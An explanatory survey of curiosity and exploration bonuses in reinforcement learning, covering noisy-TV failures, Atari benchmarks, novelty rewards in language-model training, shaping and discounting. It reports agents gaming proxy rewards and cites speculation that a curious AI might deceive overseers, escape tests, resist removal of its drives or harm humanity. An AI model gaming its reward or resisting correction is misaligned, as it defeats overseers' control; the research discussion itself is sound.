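The paper proves that, under its assumptions about noise, this reward is at least a constant multiple of the information gain and is zero only when the agent has learned nothing. It calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but a lower bound doesn't guarantee that a larger reward goes with a larger gain.

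### Noisy televisions and blank walls

An agent rewarded for surprise will keep watching a television that shows static, because it can't predict the next frame however good its model becomes, and so the reward never runs out. This is the *noisy-TV problem*. Researchers explain it by distinguishing *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which more data can't reduce. Raw prediction error includes both. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber had just proposed prediction error as a reward. He soon suggested learning progress as a remedy.

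In their large-scale curiosity study, Burda and colleagues tested agents in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end. An agent without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. When they added a television and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the reward after a long time.

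The curiosity module's features didn't prevent this. The agent's own actions changed the channel, so an encoder that has to identify those actions will keep information about the screen. Pathak and colleagues had earlier replaced 40% of their agent's view with white noise, and the agent still found the vest every time, but it had no control over the noise.

The same problem can occur without a television. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent rewarded for forward prediction error ended up walking back and forth between two rooms. The game was set up to sometimes repeat the agent's last action at random, so it was impossible to predict whether one more step at the doorway would take the agent through.

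RND avoids this trap because it doesn't predict what comes next. But *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) notes that if the noise is varied enough, an agent may never learn the target function well and can still get stuck. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* measured the effect of noise on exploration in *Mountain Car*, a task where the agent must drive a car out of a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed a random observation. The table gives the share of the car's possible positions and speeds that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

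| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error in inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least. But several other methods explored more without noise, and its lead over model disagreement in the noisy version is small compared with the variation between runs.

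These experiments don't show whether the agents would have done better with more training. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) avoids this problem by working out the best possible policy for each reward. Its example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with a display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but leaves the display switched off. The display shows random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows.

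An agent that inspects loses no information about the world, because it can simulate the display for itself. Yet when the reward is surprisal, every optimal policy skips the inspection, whatever the discount factor below 1. With a count-based bonus, the optimal policies also skip it if the run lasts at least 64 steps, because a lively display spreads the visits over more labels and keeps each count lower. The fault is in the rewards, so a better learning algorithm would only maximize them more effectively. Viteri and colleagues also find that some information-gain objectives fail. However, the undiscounted sum of information gains rewards every real improvement in exploration if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each of them some probability.

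The opposite mistake is to penalise surprise. This can be sensible where unpredictable things are dangerous, for example to keep a robot away from places where it might fall. But Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) point out in *BAMDP Shaping* that in a safe environment it can leave the agent staring at a wall, because a wall is so predictable. They also warn that, although a moderate bonus for random actions helps an agent try things out, a large one makes it behave so erratically that it is unlikely to reach anywhere interesting.

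The RND agents showed a related problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Once they had collected all the points they knew how to get, they often kept jumping over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stayed novel because surviving them is hard and therefore rare. Elsewhere the bonus was too small. To finish the first level, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer doors that give points immediately, and the bonus for saving them didn't make up for the lost points. Some designers use potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, to limit the harm from badly scaled bonuses.

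### Results on hard games

*Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart and most mistakes are fatal. The first level has 24 rooms, and most early agents scored close to zero. In 2016 the pseudo-count agent of Bellemare and colleagues learned to get through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points. They also added the bonus to another learning algorithm and ran it on 60 Atari games. The algorithm failed to do much better than random play on 15 of the games without the bonus and on 10 with it.

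RND followed in 2018. Burda and colleagues compared it with the same learning algorithm without a bonus, and with a bonus for forward prediction error, mostly over about two billion frames:

| Game | RND | No bonus | Forward prediction error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
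| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

RND made a large difference on three of the six games and little or none on the others. One longer run visited all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* and scored 17,500. Besides the bonus, the agent introduced separate value estimates for the two reward streams, each with its own discount factor.

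In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Taïga, Fedus and colleagues asked how much of this progress came from the bonuses. They added pseudo-counts, the curiosity module and RND separately to the same agent, Rainbow, and trained each version for 200 million frames. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action.

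On *Montezuma's Revenge* the bonuses clearly helped, and the older pseudo-count method scored about 5,000 points, on par with the newer methods. On the other five hard games the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy exploration, which beat them by a wide margin on *Gravitar*. On easier games, pseudo-counts lowered the agent's performance in all but one case, while RND and the curiosity module only matched the baseline. Taïga and colleagues conclude that earlier gains on the hard games may have come from better learning algorithms.

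The test put RND at a disadvantage because it used a tenth of the frames that Burda and colleagues used and left out the other techniques in their paper. Every bonus had also been tuned on *Montezuma's Revenge* alone. Even so, both studies found large gains on a few games and almost none on many others.

An agent driven only by curiosity can also score well by accident. In a large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, with no game score and no signal that a life had ended. With the curiosity module's features, these agents scored higher than a random player on 75% of the Atari games. On a few games, the curious agent did worse than random play. In *Breakout*, the agent learned to stay alive and hit bricks, because the pattern of bricks becomes harder to predict as more are knocked out, while dying returns the agent to a screen it already knows. Burda and colleagues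 suggest that game designers arrange their games to reward exploration. If so, these results may be weak evidence about other environments.

The Go-Explore agents in *First return, then explore* (2020) later set the record on *Montezuma's Revenge* with a different approach. They return to places they have already reached and explore from there. They scored over a million points, enough to overflow the game's score counter.

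### Bonuses for language models

Developers now train language models on mathematics and programming with a similarly sparse reward. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. If the model never produces a correct solution, it has nothing to learn from. Training also tends to narrow the range of solutions it tries. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists fourteen earlier attempts to add exploration to such training, several of which use the formulas above.

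A language model working on a self-contained math problem has no noisy television in its environment. *Count Counts* (2025), which adds a count-based bonus, notes that the environment's dynamics are fully known in this setting, because the next state is the text so far plus whatever the model writes next. But the model can still produce noise itself, and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that some novelty scores rise when the output is incoherent.

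It is also unclear what to count. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts final answers, because a problem has a limited number of plausible answers. If the model has given an answer N times before, the bonus is the smaller of 1 and 1/√N. A model could earn this bonus by attaching a strange answer to the same reasoning, so the method uses the bonus to train only the reasoning, not the answer.

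Counting whole lines of reasoning is harder. *CDE* (2025) sorted numerical summaries of the reasoning into the cells of a grid and counted visits to each cell, but the summaries didn't separate different ways of reasoning well enough, so it switched to the model's own measure of novelty. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) takes features φ from the model's internal activations and uses an elliptical bonus. In its standard form, the bonus is √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where the matrix Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over earlier answers. The bonus is large when φ points in a direction that earlier answers have rarely covered. If every state had its own feature, the formula would reduce to 1/√n for a state visited n times.

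One remedy for incoherent output is to give the novelty bonus only to correct solutions. *ExTra* (2026) does this by comparing each correct solution with a memory of earlier ones. It adds the bonus after the usual rescaling of rewards within a group of solutions, because adding it earlier would shrink or distort the effect of being correct.

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, also give the bonus only to correct solutions, reporting that otherwise the model could earn more by "generating novel garbage". When they added an RND bonus directly to DAPO, a standard algorithm for this kind of training, the solutions became more varied, but accuracy in mathematics fell slightly and the model did worse on tests of general knowledge. They argue that the reward covers only a small part of what a language model knows, so training can't detect or repair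 damage to the rest.

Their solution is to use two copies of the model. An *explorer* trains with the bonus:

reward = correctness + 0.5 × novelty (if correct) + length penalty

The correctness term is +1 or −1, and the novelty term is an RND error computed from the model's internal activations. The shortest acceptable correct solution to each problem is kept, up to 500 in all, and a separate student model is trained to imitate these solutions. The student then trains with DAPO and never receives a novelty reward.

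They tested this on three small models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, training the explorer for 200 steps, the student for 100, and DAPO for 300. On mathematics benchmarks, one round of the method beat DAPO even when DAPO trained for four times as many steps. The student had higher average accuracy and was more likely to solve a problem at least once in up to 64 attempts. Splitting the same budget over several rounds and several explorers improved the results further. The student did best with a bonus weight of about 0.5, which suggests that the novelty reward helped beyond the effect of filtering and imitation. Nobody has yet shown the same for large models or for tasks outside mathematics.

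A novelty bonus may add little when the model already tries many things. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a model to answer questions by looking up passages. One version received a reward only for the right answer. Another received an extra 0.1 when it retrieved a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. The version without the bonus gained more new abilities, but the comparison isn't quite fair because a hardware conflict stopped the other run after 700 of its 1,000 steps. The model was already producing 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem before training, so the bonus could add little.

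*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) concludes that no exploration method has become established for language models, partly because researchers have tested their bonuses in such different settings. It also describes an alternative that rewards a group of attempts if at least one succeeds, which requires no measure of novelty. Walder and Karkhanis, whom it cites, found that training with larger groups kept the model's solutions more varied and increased the number of problems it solved at least once.

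## Novelty as an end or as a means

Punjwani and Goldblum gave their novelty reward to an explorer but not to the student that learned from the explorer. Designers of other agents face a similar choice between making novelty something the agent values for itself and using it as a temporary guide that stops mattering once the agent has learned its task. The choice matters late in training, when an agent that values novelty for itself will still give up extrinsic reward to get it.

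### What information is worth

An agent with unlimited computing power could work out when to explore by solving a *Bayes-adaptive MDP*. The agent starts with a prior probability for each MDP it might be in. The state of the Bayes-adaptive MDP consists of the physical state s and the history h of the agent's observations, actions and rewards. A learning algorithm is a policy for the Bayes-adaptive MDP, since it maps histories to actions. The best policy takes account of what the agent would learn from each action, and explores only when doing so raises the expected return. If γ is low enough, it may never explore.

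Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a state in this problem into two parts:

V\*(s, h) = [V\*(s, h) − V\*(s, h₀)] + V\*(s, h₀)

V\* is the highest expected return, and h₀ is the history before the agent has learned anything. The difference in square brackets is the *value of information*, the gain in expected return from what the agent has learned. The last term is the *value of opportunity*, the value the physical state would have for an agent with only its initial beliefs.

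Suppose one of two levers always pays 1, the other never pays, and the agent has ten pulls. After the first pull, the agent knows which lever pays and can expect to earn 9 from the remaining nine pulls. If it had learned nothing from the first pull, it could expect only 8.5, because it would have to guess once more. The value of opportunity is therefore 8.5 and the value of information is 0.5. An hour of television static adds a lot to the agent's history, but it has no value of information if it can't help the agent earn more. Searching an empty part of a maze has such value because it leaves a smaller area to search.

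By this definition, bad news can have negative value. If an agent discovers that its only lever never gives a reward, its expected return falls, even though it now knows more.

Commonly used learning algorithms don't take the value of information into account. Lidayan and colleagues see most intrinsic rewards as substitutes for this value, including those based on visit counts, prediction error and information gain. Other added rewards reflect the value of opportunity, such as a reward for keeping a football robot close to the ball. Both kinds help to the extent that they match the real value. A bonus for surprise fails when an agent faces a noisy television, because the noise stays surprising but offers no useful information.

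### Shaping that cancels out

Even a helpful bonus can distort what the agent does after it has finished learning. *Potential-based shaping* avoids this. The designer gives each state a number φ(s), its potential, and adds this reward to every step:

shaping reward = γφ(next state) − φ(state)

Over a whole life, nearly all of it cancels, just as in Gershman's expected prediction error. If φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the last term shrinks to nothing and the total is

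Σ γᵗ[γφ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)] = −φ(s₀)

The agent can't change its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change. Ng and colleagues proved this for ordinary MDPs in 1999.

If the can-collecting robot has a γ of 0.9, and a high battery has a potential of 10 and a low one a potential of 0, recharging earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. If the battery runs low again on the next step, the robot receives a shaping reward of −10, which is worth −9 after discounting. The two rewards cancel, so the robot gains nothing by repeatedly draining and recharging its battery. The rewards of Sorg's bicycle agent, which rode in circles, did not cancel in this way.

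An ordinary potential can't reward novelty, because it depends only on the physical state, and a room looks the same on every visit. Lidayan and colleagues therefore let the potential depend on the history:

shaping reward = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

For example, φ could be the number of different states the agent has visited. With γ at 0.99 and 50 states visited so far, reaching a new state gives a bonus of 0.99 × 51 − 50 = 0.49, and returning to an old one gives 0.99 × 50 − 50 = −0.5. Visiting a new state gives a larger bonus at each step, but the discounted total of the bonuses over the agent's lifetime is fixed in advance, so an agent that planned through all its future learning would ignore them. The bonus can still help an agent that doesn't plan so far ahead.

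Lidayan and colleagues prove that shaping of this form never changes which learning algorithm is best in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. They also prove that no other form of added reward can guarantee this for every problem.

### Testing the guarantee

Their first experiment used *meta-learning*, in which an outer algorithm trains an agent to learn well. The agent, a small neural network, played a game with two levers that gave rewards with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. It had ten pulls per game and wasn't told which lever was better. Only the outer algorithm received the shaping reward.

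Without shaping, early versions of the agent explored too much, and the outer algorithm corrected this slowly. The researchers then set φ to the number of pulls of whichever lever had paid first, which encouraged the agent to stay with that lever. With this shaping, the agent approached the best possible score sooner and still ended up with the best strategy. When the outer algorithm instead received the same count directly as a reward, the final agent stayed with that lever too much. If the first pull pays, there is a 1 in 10 chance that it came from the worse lever, and this agent would keep pulling that lever regardless of later results.

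Most reinforcement learning has no outer algorithm. The agent looks for a policy that does well in its current MDP, one episode at a time, while the history continues to grow across episodes. Within an episode the shaping rewards no longer cancel completely, because φ at the last step depends on what the agent did. Lidayan and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this case if φ is bounded and never falls during training. Such a potential can rise by a given amount only a limited number of times, so for any margin, however small, there is a point in training after which the policy that maximises the shaped return comes within that margin of the best true return. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

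A test with 100 levers shows why the conditions matter. One lever gave a reward of 10 and the others gave nothing. When the potential was the number of different levers tried, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus, then settled on the one that gave the reward. Another agent, which received a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls, alternated indefinitely between the rewarded lever and the others because that bonus never ran out.

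In *Mountain Car*, the car has to back up one slope to gather enough speed to climb the other. The agent loses 1 per step until it reaches the goal, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues compared three ways of encouraging it to move away from the bottom of the valley, with ten runs of each:

| Added reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance from the bottom | Went further at first, then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus |
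| Potential equal to the current distance | Kept the best policy but didn't help learning |
| Potential equal to the greatest distance so far, smoothed | Reached the goal sooner and kept the best policy |

The middle row shows that harmless shaping can also be useless. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the agent lost its reward each time the car rolled back, although rolling back is part of the solution. The greatest distance reached so far doesn't fall when the car rolls back.

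People who understood the task designed these potentials. Curiosity in Pathak and colleagues' sense is harder to convert into a potential, because prediction error goes up and down. Lidayan and colleagues propose splitting it into two parts. The first is an ordinary potential that measures how badly a fixed model predicts the features of a state. The second is the best accuracy the agent's own model has achieved so far on a fixed set of transitions. Watching a noisy television can't raise that accuracy forever, so the agent has no reason to keep watching. The designer can refresh the fixed model and the transitions during training, but only between episodes.

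An earlier method by Forbes and colleagues subtracts all of an episode's bonuses at the last step. Lidayan and colleagues consider this unsuitable for bonuses that reward information, which is still useful after the episode ends.

### Improvement without a reward for it

Xiang and Gershman (2025), in *Modeling intrinsic motivation as reflective planning*, study competence rather than novelty, and use no added reward. They propose that people work to get better at things for the reward that improvement will let them earn later, not because improvement is rewarding in itself. In their account, people plan over a state that includes their own competence, a problem they call a *reflective MDP*.

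At each step, the agent chooses a task of difficulty d and an effort between 0 and 1. With c for competence and the settings in their simulations:

chance of success = 1/(1 + exp[−2(c × effort − d)])

reward = d × chance of success − 0.2 × effort

new c = c + 2 × effort × exp[−(c − d)²/2]

Harder tasks pay more, effort is unpleasant, and competence grows fastest on tasks that match it. An agent with a competence of 10, working at full effort, might compare two tasks:

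| Difficulty | Chance of success | Reward now | Gain in competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 95% | 7.9 | 0.65 |
| 9.5 | 73% | 6.7 | 1.76 |

An agent that counts only the next reward takes the easier task, but with a discount factor γ of 0.9 the harder one is better. The harder task earns about 1.2 less reward now, but the extra competence adds roughly 1 at each later step, so the agent makes up the loss within two steps. An observer might conclude that this agent enjoys a challenge, although its only reward is extrinsic.

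Xiang and Gershman compared reflective planning with three other models. One ignored the future, one planned as if competence never changed, and one received an intrinsic reward for every gain in competence. They tested the models against published findings about learning, such as that students progress more on tasks they are ready for, and more with teachers who keep raising the level. Only reflective planning and the intrinsic-reward model reproduced the overall patterns. Because both did, these findings can't establish whether improvement is an end or a means.

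Two further findings fit reflective planning better than an intrinsic reward. In a field experiment, Robinson and colleagues found that students who received a one-off award for perfect attendance attended less in the following month. Xiang and Gershman simulated this with a reward of 100 for any task above a certain difficulty and nothing for easier ones. The reflective agent improved until it could earn the reward and then stopped, whereas the agent with the intrinsic reward kept improving. Frequent bad news about progress also discourages people, and a reminder that the goal is attainable reduces the effect. In the simulation, a reflective agent with γ at 0.5 gave up on a hard goal but pursued an easy one, while one with γ at 0.9 pursued both. The agent with the intrinsic reward didn't show this pattern.

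The comparison depends heavily on the size of the intrinsic reward. Xiang and Gershman multiplied it by the largest available extrinsic reward to put the two on a similar scale. They report that without this step, the intrinsic model behaved almost exactly like the reflective one unless competence was its only source of reward. The simulations therefore count against a strong, constant drive to improve, but a weak one could coexist with planning. School attendance is also a rough proxy for competence.

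The idea should also apply to novelty. An agent's knowledge can be part of its state, just as its competence can, and a Bayes-adaptive MDP already includes that knowledge. The agent would then seek new information whenever it expected the information to be useful. The difficulty is the amount of planning required, because there are vastly more possible histories than levels of competence.

### When the agent stops at the means

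Designers who can't rely on planning often reward useful intermediate steps directly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can go. They distinguish *terminal goals*, which people want for themselves, from *instrumental goals*, which people want because they lead to something else. Their example has three states in a row:

- The common state has a reward of 0. When the agent tries to leave, it usually fails.
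- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal goal has a large reward, M. The agent then returns to the common state.

Let M be 20, and let each attempt to leave the common state succeed with probability 1/100. A full round then takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state and one in each of the other two states. Suppose the designer wants to encourage the agent and gives the instrumental goal a reward of +1 instead of −1. This altered reward is the *proxy*.

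| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 21/102, about 0.21 | 19/102, about 0.19 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | 1 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the proxy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, which is the worst possible result under the true reward. The terminal goal still gives twenty times as much reward per visit, but reaching it again takes too long. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 for the instrumental goal would have the same effect.

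Marklund and colleagues call this error *conflation*, meaning that the proxy mixes a state's reward with its value. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because the terminal goal comes next. In this example, the proxy is equivalent to about 90% reward and 10% value, and about 6% value would be enough to trap the agent. They prove that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to the worst outcome if M is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. They expect similar trouble in more complicated environments where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some useful but unrewarding state is easy to stay in, but they have not proved a general theorem for such environments.

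Potential-based shaping would have encouraged the agent safely. If the instrumental goal has a potential of 2, all other states have a potential of 0 and there is no discounting, shaping adds 2 to the agent's reward when it arrives at the goal, adds nothing while it stays and subtracts 2 when it leaves. The agent would still lose 1 for each step it stayed there.

A system that learns from human choices can also come to value a proxy as an end. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste of vegetables, or may dislike it but want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues show that a standard method of learning rewards from comparisons can wrongly infer that the health-conscious person likes the taste. When people compare single steps and take the future into account, the method learns the value of each state instead of its reward.

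The paper is about instrumental goals in general, so applying it to novelty is an inference. The comparison is reasonable because exploration is usually a means to something else and a bonus rewards it as if it were an end, but it depends on whether the bonus wears off. Suppose the instrumental goal kept its true reward of −1 and earned a count-based bonus of 2/√n on the nth visit. The total would be 1 on the first visit, 0.41 on the second and 0.15 on the third, and by then moving on would be better. A bonus for surprise would stay high at a source of endless noise, so the agent would stay there.

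### Whether a capable agent needs curiosity

The main argument for building novelty into the reward is that an agent can't plan well before it has learned much. When extrinsic reward is rare, the agent also can't learn from it that exploring is useful. Novelty bonuses helped with this problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*. More recently, *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, 2026) reports that robots with a curiosity reward learned to follow instructions significantly faster. The difference was greatest on complex tasks such as pushing an object of a given shape and colour in a given direction. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* also describes robot experiments in which intrinsic motivation made learning more efficient.

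Results like these are good evidence that curiosity speeds up learning, but they don't show that an agent has to go on valuing novelty afterwards. Nate Soares makes a similar point in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, where he separates three things that people call curiosity: a pleasure that people value for its own sake, a drive that evolution used to produce certain behaviour, and the behaviour, such as investigating whatever is confusing. An AI that achieves difficult things probably needs the behaviour, but that doesn't mean it will have the drive or value the pleasure.

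In chess, for comparison, losing the queen is nearly always bad, but AlphaZero learned to play at a superhuman level without any reward for keeping it. The program was rewarded only for winning, and it learned the queen's value from that. People, too, will read a very boring book if they need the information in it.

One reader replied to Soares by asking how an agent becomes able to arrive at curious behaviour by planning. Until it can, this reader argued, a curiosity drive is a very effective addition to the reward, so powerful AI systems will probably have one unless their designers make an effort to avoid it.

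Another reply to Soares took the opposite view, that agents will learn curiosity from reward alone when it is useful, and only then. A kitten has to play because it can't inherit its mother's skill at hunting, but a robot can start with a copy of another robot's trained network. A large group of robots might explore without any curious members if each acted with complete conviction on a different theory of the world and all of them learned from the ones that succeeded or failed. The commenter also pointed out that people have already produced a huge amount of data about trying things, and that GPT-4 did well without any built-in drives of this kind.

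Lidayan and colleagues' results from a two-lever game partly support the second reply. With only the extrinsic reward and no shaping, the outer algorithm gradually produced an agent that explored sensibly. But that agent played many short games, and nearly all of them gave some reward. An agent on its own in a world with almost no reward has nothing comparable to learn from. It needs a bonus, experience of easier worlds, or data from someone who has already explored.

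### Could an agent come to prefer intrinsic reward?

A more speculative argument, based on human psychology, is that advanced agents will come to value intrinsic reward above extrinsic reward whatever their designers intend. People spend much of their time on things that nobody pays them to do, and Edward Deci found in early work that paying people for an activity can weaken their interest in it. If preferring intrinsic reward is part of general intelligence, then a similar preference in an AI might be a sign that it is becoming generally intelligent.

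A strong preference for intrinsic reward doesn't require much intelligence, though. The reward function that Singh and colleagues found for their simple foraging agent gave much more weight to visiting neglected places than to eating, and the agent could not change it.

A better version of the argument depends on the difference between a reward function and what an agent learns to value. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug. The drug would be rewarding, but the person expects to become addicted and doesn't want that, and this learned value outweighs the reward. An agent could likewise learn to value discovery more or less than its reward function rewards it. This matters more if agents do much of their learning while people are using them, after the designer has stopped supplying rewards. Designers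 therefore have a reason to be careful about which drives an agent has by then, but the argument doesn't imply that curiosity in particular will outweigh the others.

Some people would welcome a curious AI. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, by Scott Alexander, quotes Elon Musk's argument that an AI that wants to understand the universe would be on humanity's side, because humanity is more interesting than its absence. Soares replies in a footnote that keeping people around is not the most efficient way to satisfy curiosity. An AI might find people interesting but find something else more interesting, or lose interest in them once it had learned what it wanted to know.

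### Curiosity as a safety problem

Byrnes accepts much of the case for curiosity but thinks curiosity makes safety harder. He writes about *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical AI with abilities as general as a person's that learns by methods similar to the brain's. *Two subsystems*, an early post in his series on the subject, lists a curiosity drive among the things plausibly essential for general intelligence. In a later post, *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), Byrnes warns that such an AI might satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things people care about much more. If it were curious enough about patterns in the digits of π, it might want to wipe out humanity and cover the Earth with computers that calculate more digits.

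Byrnes proposes switching off the curiosity drive once an AI is intelligent enough to seek information because the information is useful. By then curiosity is a distraction, so removing it should eventually make the AI more capable as well as safer. Byrnes therefore regards curiosity as a smaller problem than other parts of alignment, for which nobody has any plan.

It is hard to know when to remove the drive, because the AI may never become capable if the designers act too early and may already be dangerous if they wait too long. They might have to find the right moment by trial and error, on systems that could be trying to deceive them or escape the tests, and Byrnes says he has no great answer. Removing a reward also doesn't immediately remove what the agent has learned to value. In the same post, Byrnes argues that agents with many different goals have a reason to prevent those goals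 from changing. An AI that had come to value discovery might therefore resist losing its curiosity.

Shaping with a bounded potential would remove the need to choose a date, since its influence fades as the agent learns. But in Byrnes's example, if the potential is the number of digits of π that the AI knows, it can rise forever, and Lidayan and colleagues' guarantee for ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't apply. A potential of 1 − 1/(number of digits known) can never exceed 1, so further digits soon add almost nothing. Even then, the guarantee is only that the agent will end up close to the best policy for its extrinsic reward, which may poorly describe what people want.

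Byrnes has since suggested a use for something like curiosity. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) proposes that a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding could help to make an AI honest. He bases this partly on his own experience, tracing both his scruples about honesty and his urge to share what he works out to the same feelings. The dislike of confusion wouldn't be enough, because any agent with goals has practical reasons to avoid confusion. The AI would also need something like the human desire for approval, so that it could come to take pride in being honest and clear. Byrnes calls the scheme "crazy and convoluted" and is still unsure how the mechanism works in people.

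## How discounting enters the objective

A novelty bonus is optional, but an agent whose task has no fixed end needs a rule for weighing early rewards against late ones. Most reinforcement learning uses *exponential discounting*, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. An endless reward of 1 per step then has a total value of 1/(1 − γ). Researchers call this number the agent's *effective horizon* because rewards much more than that many steps away hardly affect what the agent does.

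The effective horizon is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. The weights fall gradually rather than stopping at the horizon:

| Delay in steps | Weight with γ = 0.9 | Weight with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |

Small changes in γ matter a lot when it is close to 1. Pitis (2019) points out in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 makes a steady stream of reward worth over 10% more. The agent's horizon in seconds also depends on how long each step lasts. With γ at 0.99, an agent that acts once a second has a horizon of 100 seconds, but one that acts ten times a second has a horizon of only 10 seconds.

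### Plans that hold and plans that don't

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 10 now or 15 in two days, and its discount factor γ is 0.9 per day. The 15 is worth 15 × 0.81 = 12.15 to it now, so it waits. If both rewards move ten days further away, both values shrink by the same factor, 0.9¹⁰, and the agent still prefers the 15. A less patient agent with γ = 0.8 prefers the 10 in both cases.

This property is called *time consistency*. If the agent judges a plan best now, it will still judge it best when the later steps arrive. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that exponential discounting is the only rule based purely on delay that has this property. The agent's ranking never changes only if the relative weight of two rewards a fixed time apart is the same however far off the pair is. If d(t) is the weight at delay t, then d(t + s)/d(t) = d(s) for every t and s, and the only declining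 weights that satisfy this are powers of a constant.

*Hyperbolic discounting* uses the weight 1/(1 + kt) instead, where a larger k means more impatience. The weight falls steeply at first and then levels off. With k at 1 per day, the same two rewards compare like this:

| When the 10 is available | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15, two days later |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 5 |
| In 3 days | 2.5 | 2.5 |
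| In 10 days | 0.91 | 1.15 |

Ten days ahead, the agent plans to wait for the reward of 15. Once the reward of 10 is less than three days away, the agent prefers to take that instead, although it has learned nothing new about either reward. If the agent could foresee this switch, it would have a reason to give up the option of taking the 10 while it still preferred the 15.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how people's preferences can reverse with delay. Many people would take $1 million from a stranger today over a promised $1.1 million tomorrow, but would choose the $1.1 million if the dates were 365 and 366 days away. The reversal might not appear with $1 and $1.10, because people's discount rates vary with the size of the reward.

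### An average over unknown dangers

One reason to discount a later reward is that the agent may not survive to collect it. Suppose the agent faces a constant risk λ of dying per unit time, called the *hazard rate*. Its chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), which equals γᵗ if γ = e^(−λ). An agent that doesn't discount but has a 1% chance of dying at each step therefore assigns each policy the same value as an immortal agent with γ = 0.99 does.

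The biologist Peter Sozou asked in 1998 what happens when the agent doesn't know λ. It then has to average its chance of survival over all the hazard rates it considers possible. If it gives them the probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has a mean of k and makes low rates likelier than high ones, the average is

∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

An average of exponentials can give a hyperbola. A case with two possible hazards shows why the curve flattens. Suppose the agent's chance of surviving each day is either 90% or 50%, and it considers the two equally likely. Its chance of surviving the first day is 70%. If it is still alive after ten days, it almost certainly faces the lower hazard, so its chance of surviving the eleventh is about 90%. One more day of waiting therefore reduces a reward's expected value much less later on than at the start. Other beliefs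 about the hazard produce other curves, and Dasgupta and Maskin showed that uncertainty about when a reward will arrive can also lead to hyperbolic discounting.

This derivation doesn't fully justify the change of mind. An agent that reaches day 10 alive has evidence that the hazard is low. Updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule lowers its k from 1 to 1/11, and 15 in two days is then worth about 12.7, so it sticks to its plan. Only an agent that doesn't update its beliefs and keeps using k = 1 takes the 10.

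### Learning with many discount factors

Hyperbolic weights don't fit the Bellman equation, which multiplies the value of the next state by the same γ at every step. Fedus and colleagues got around this with the identity

∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt)

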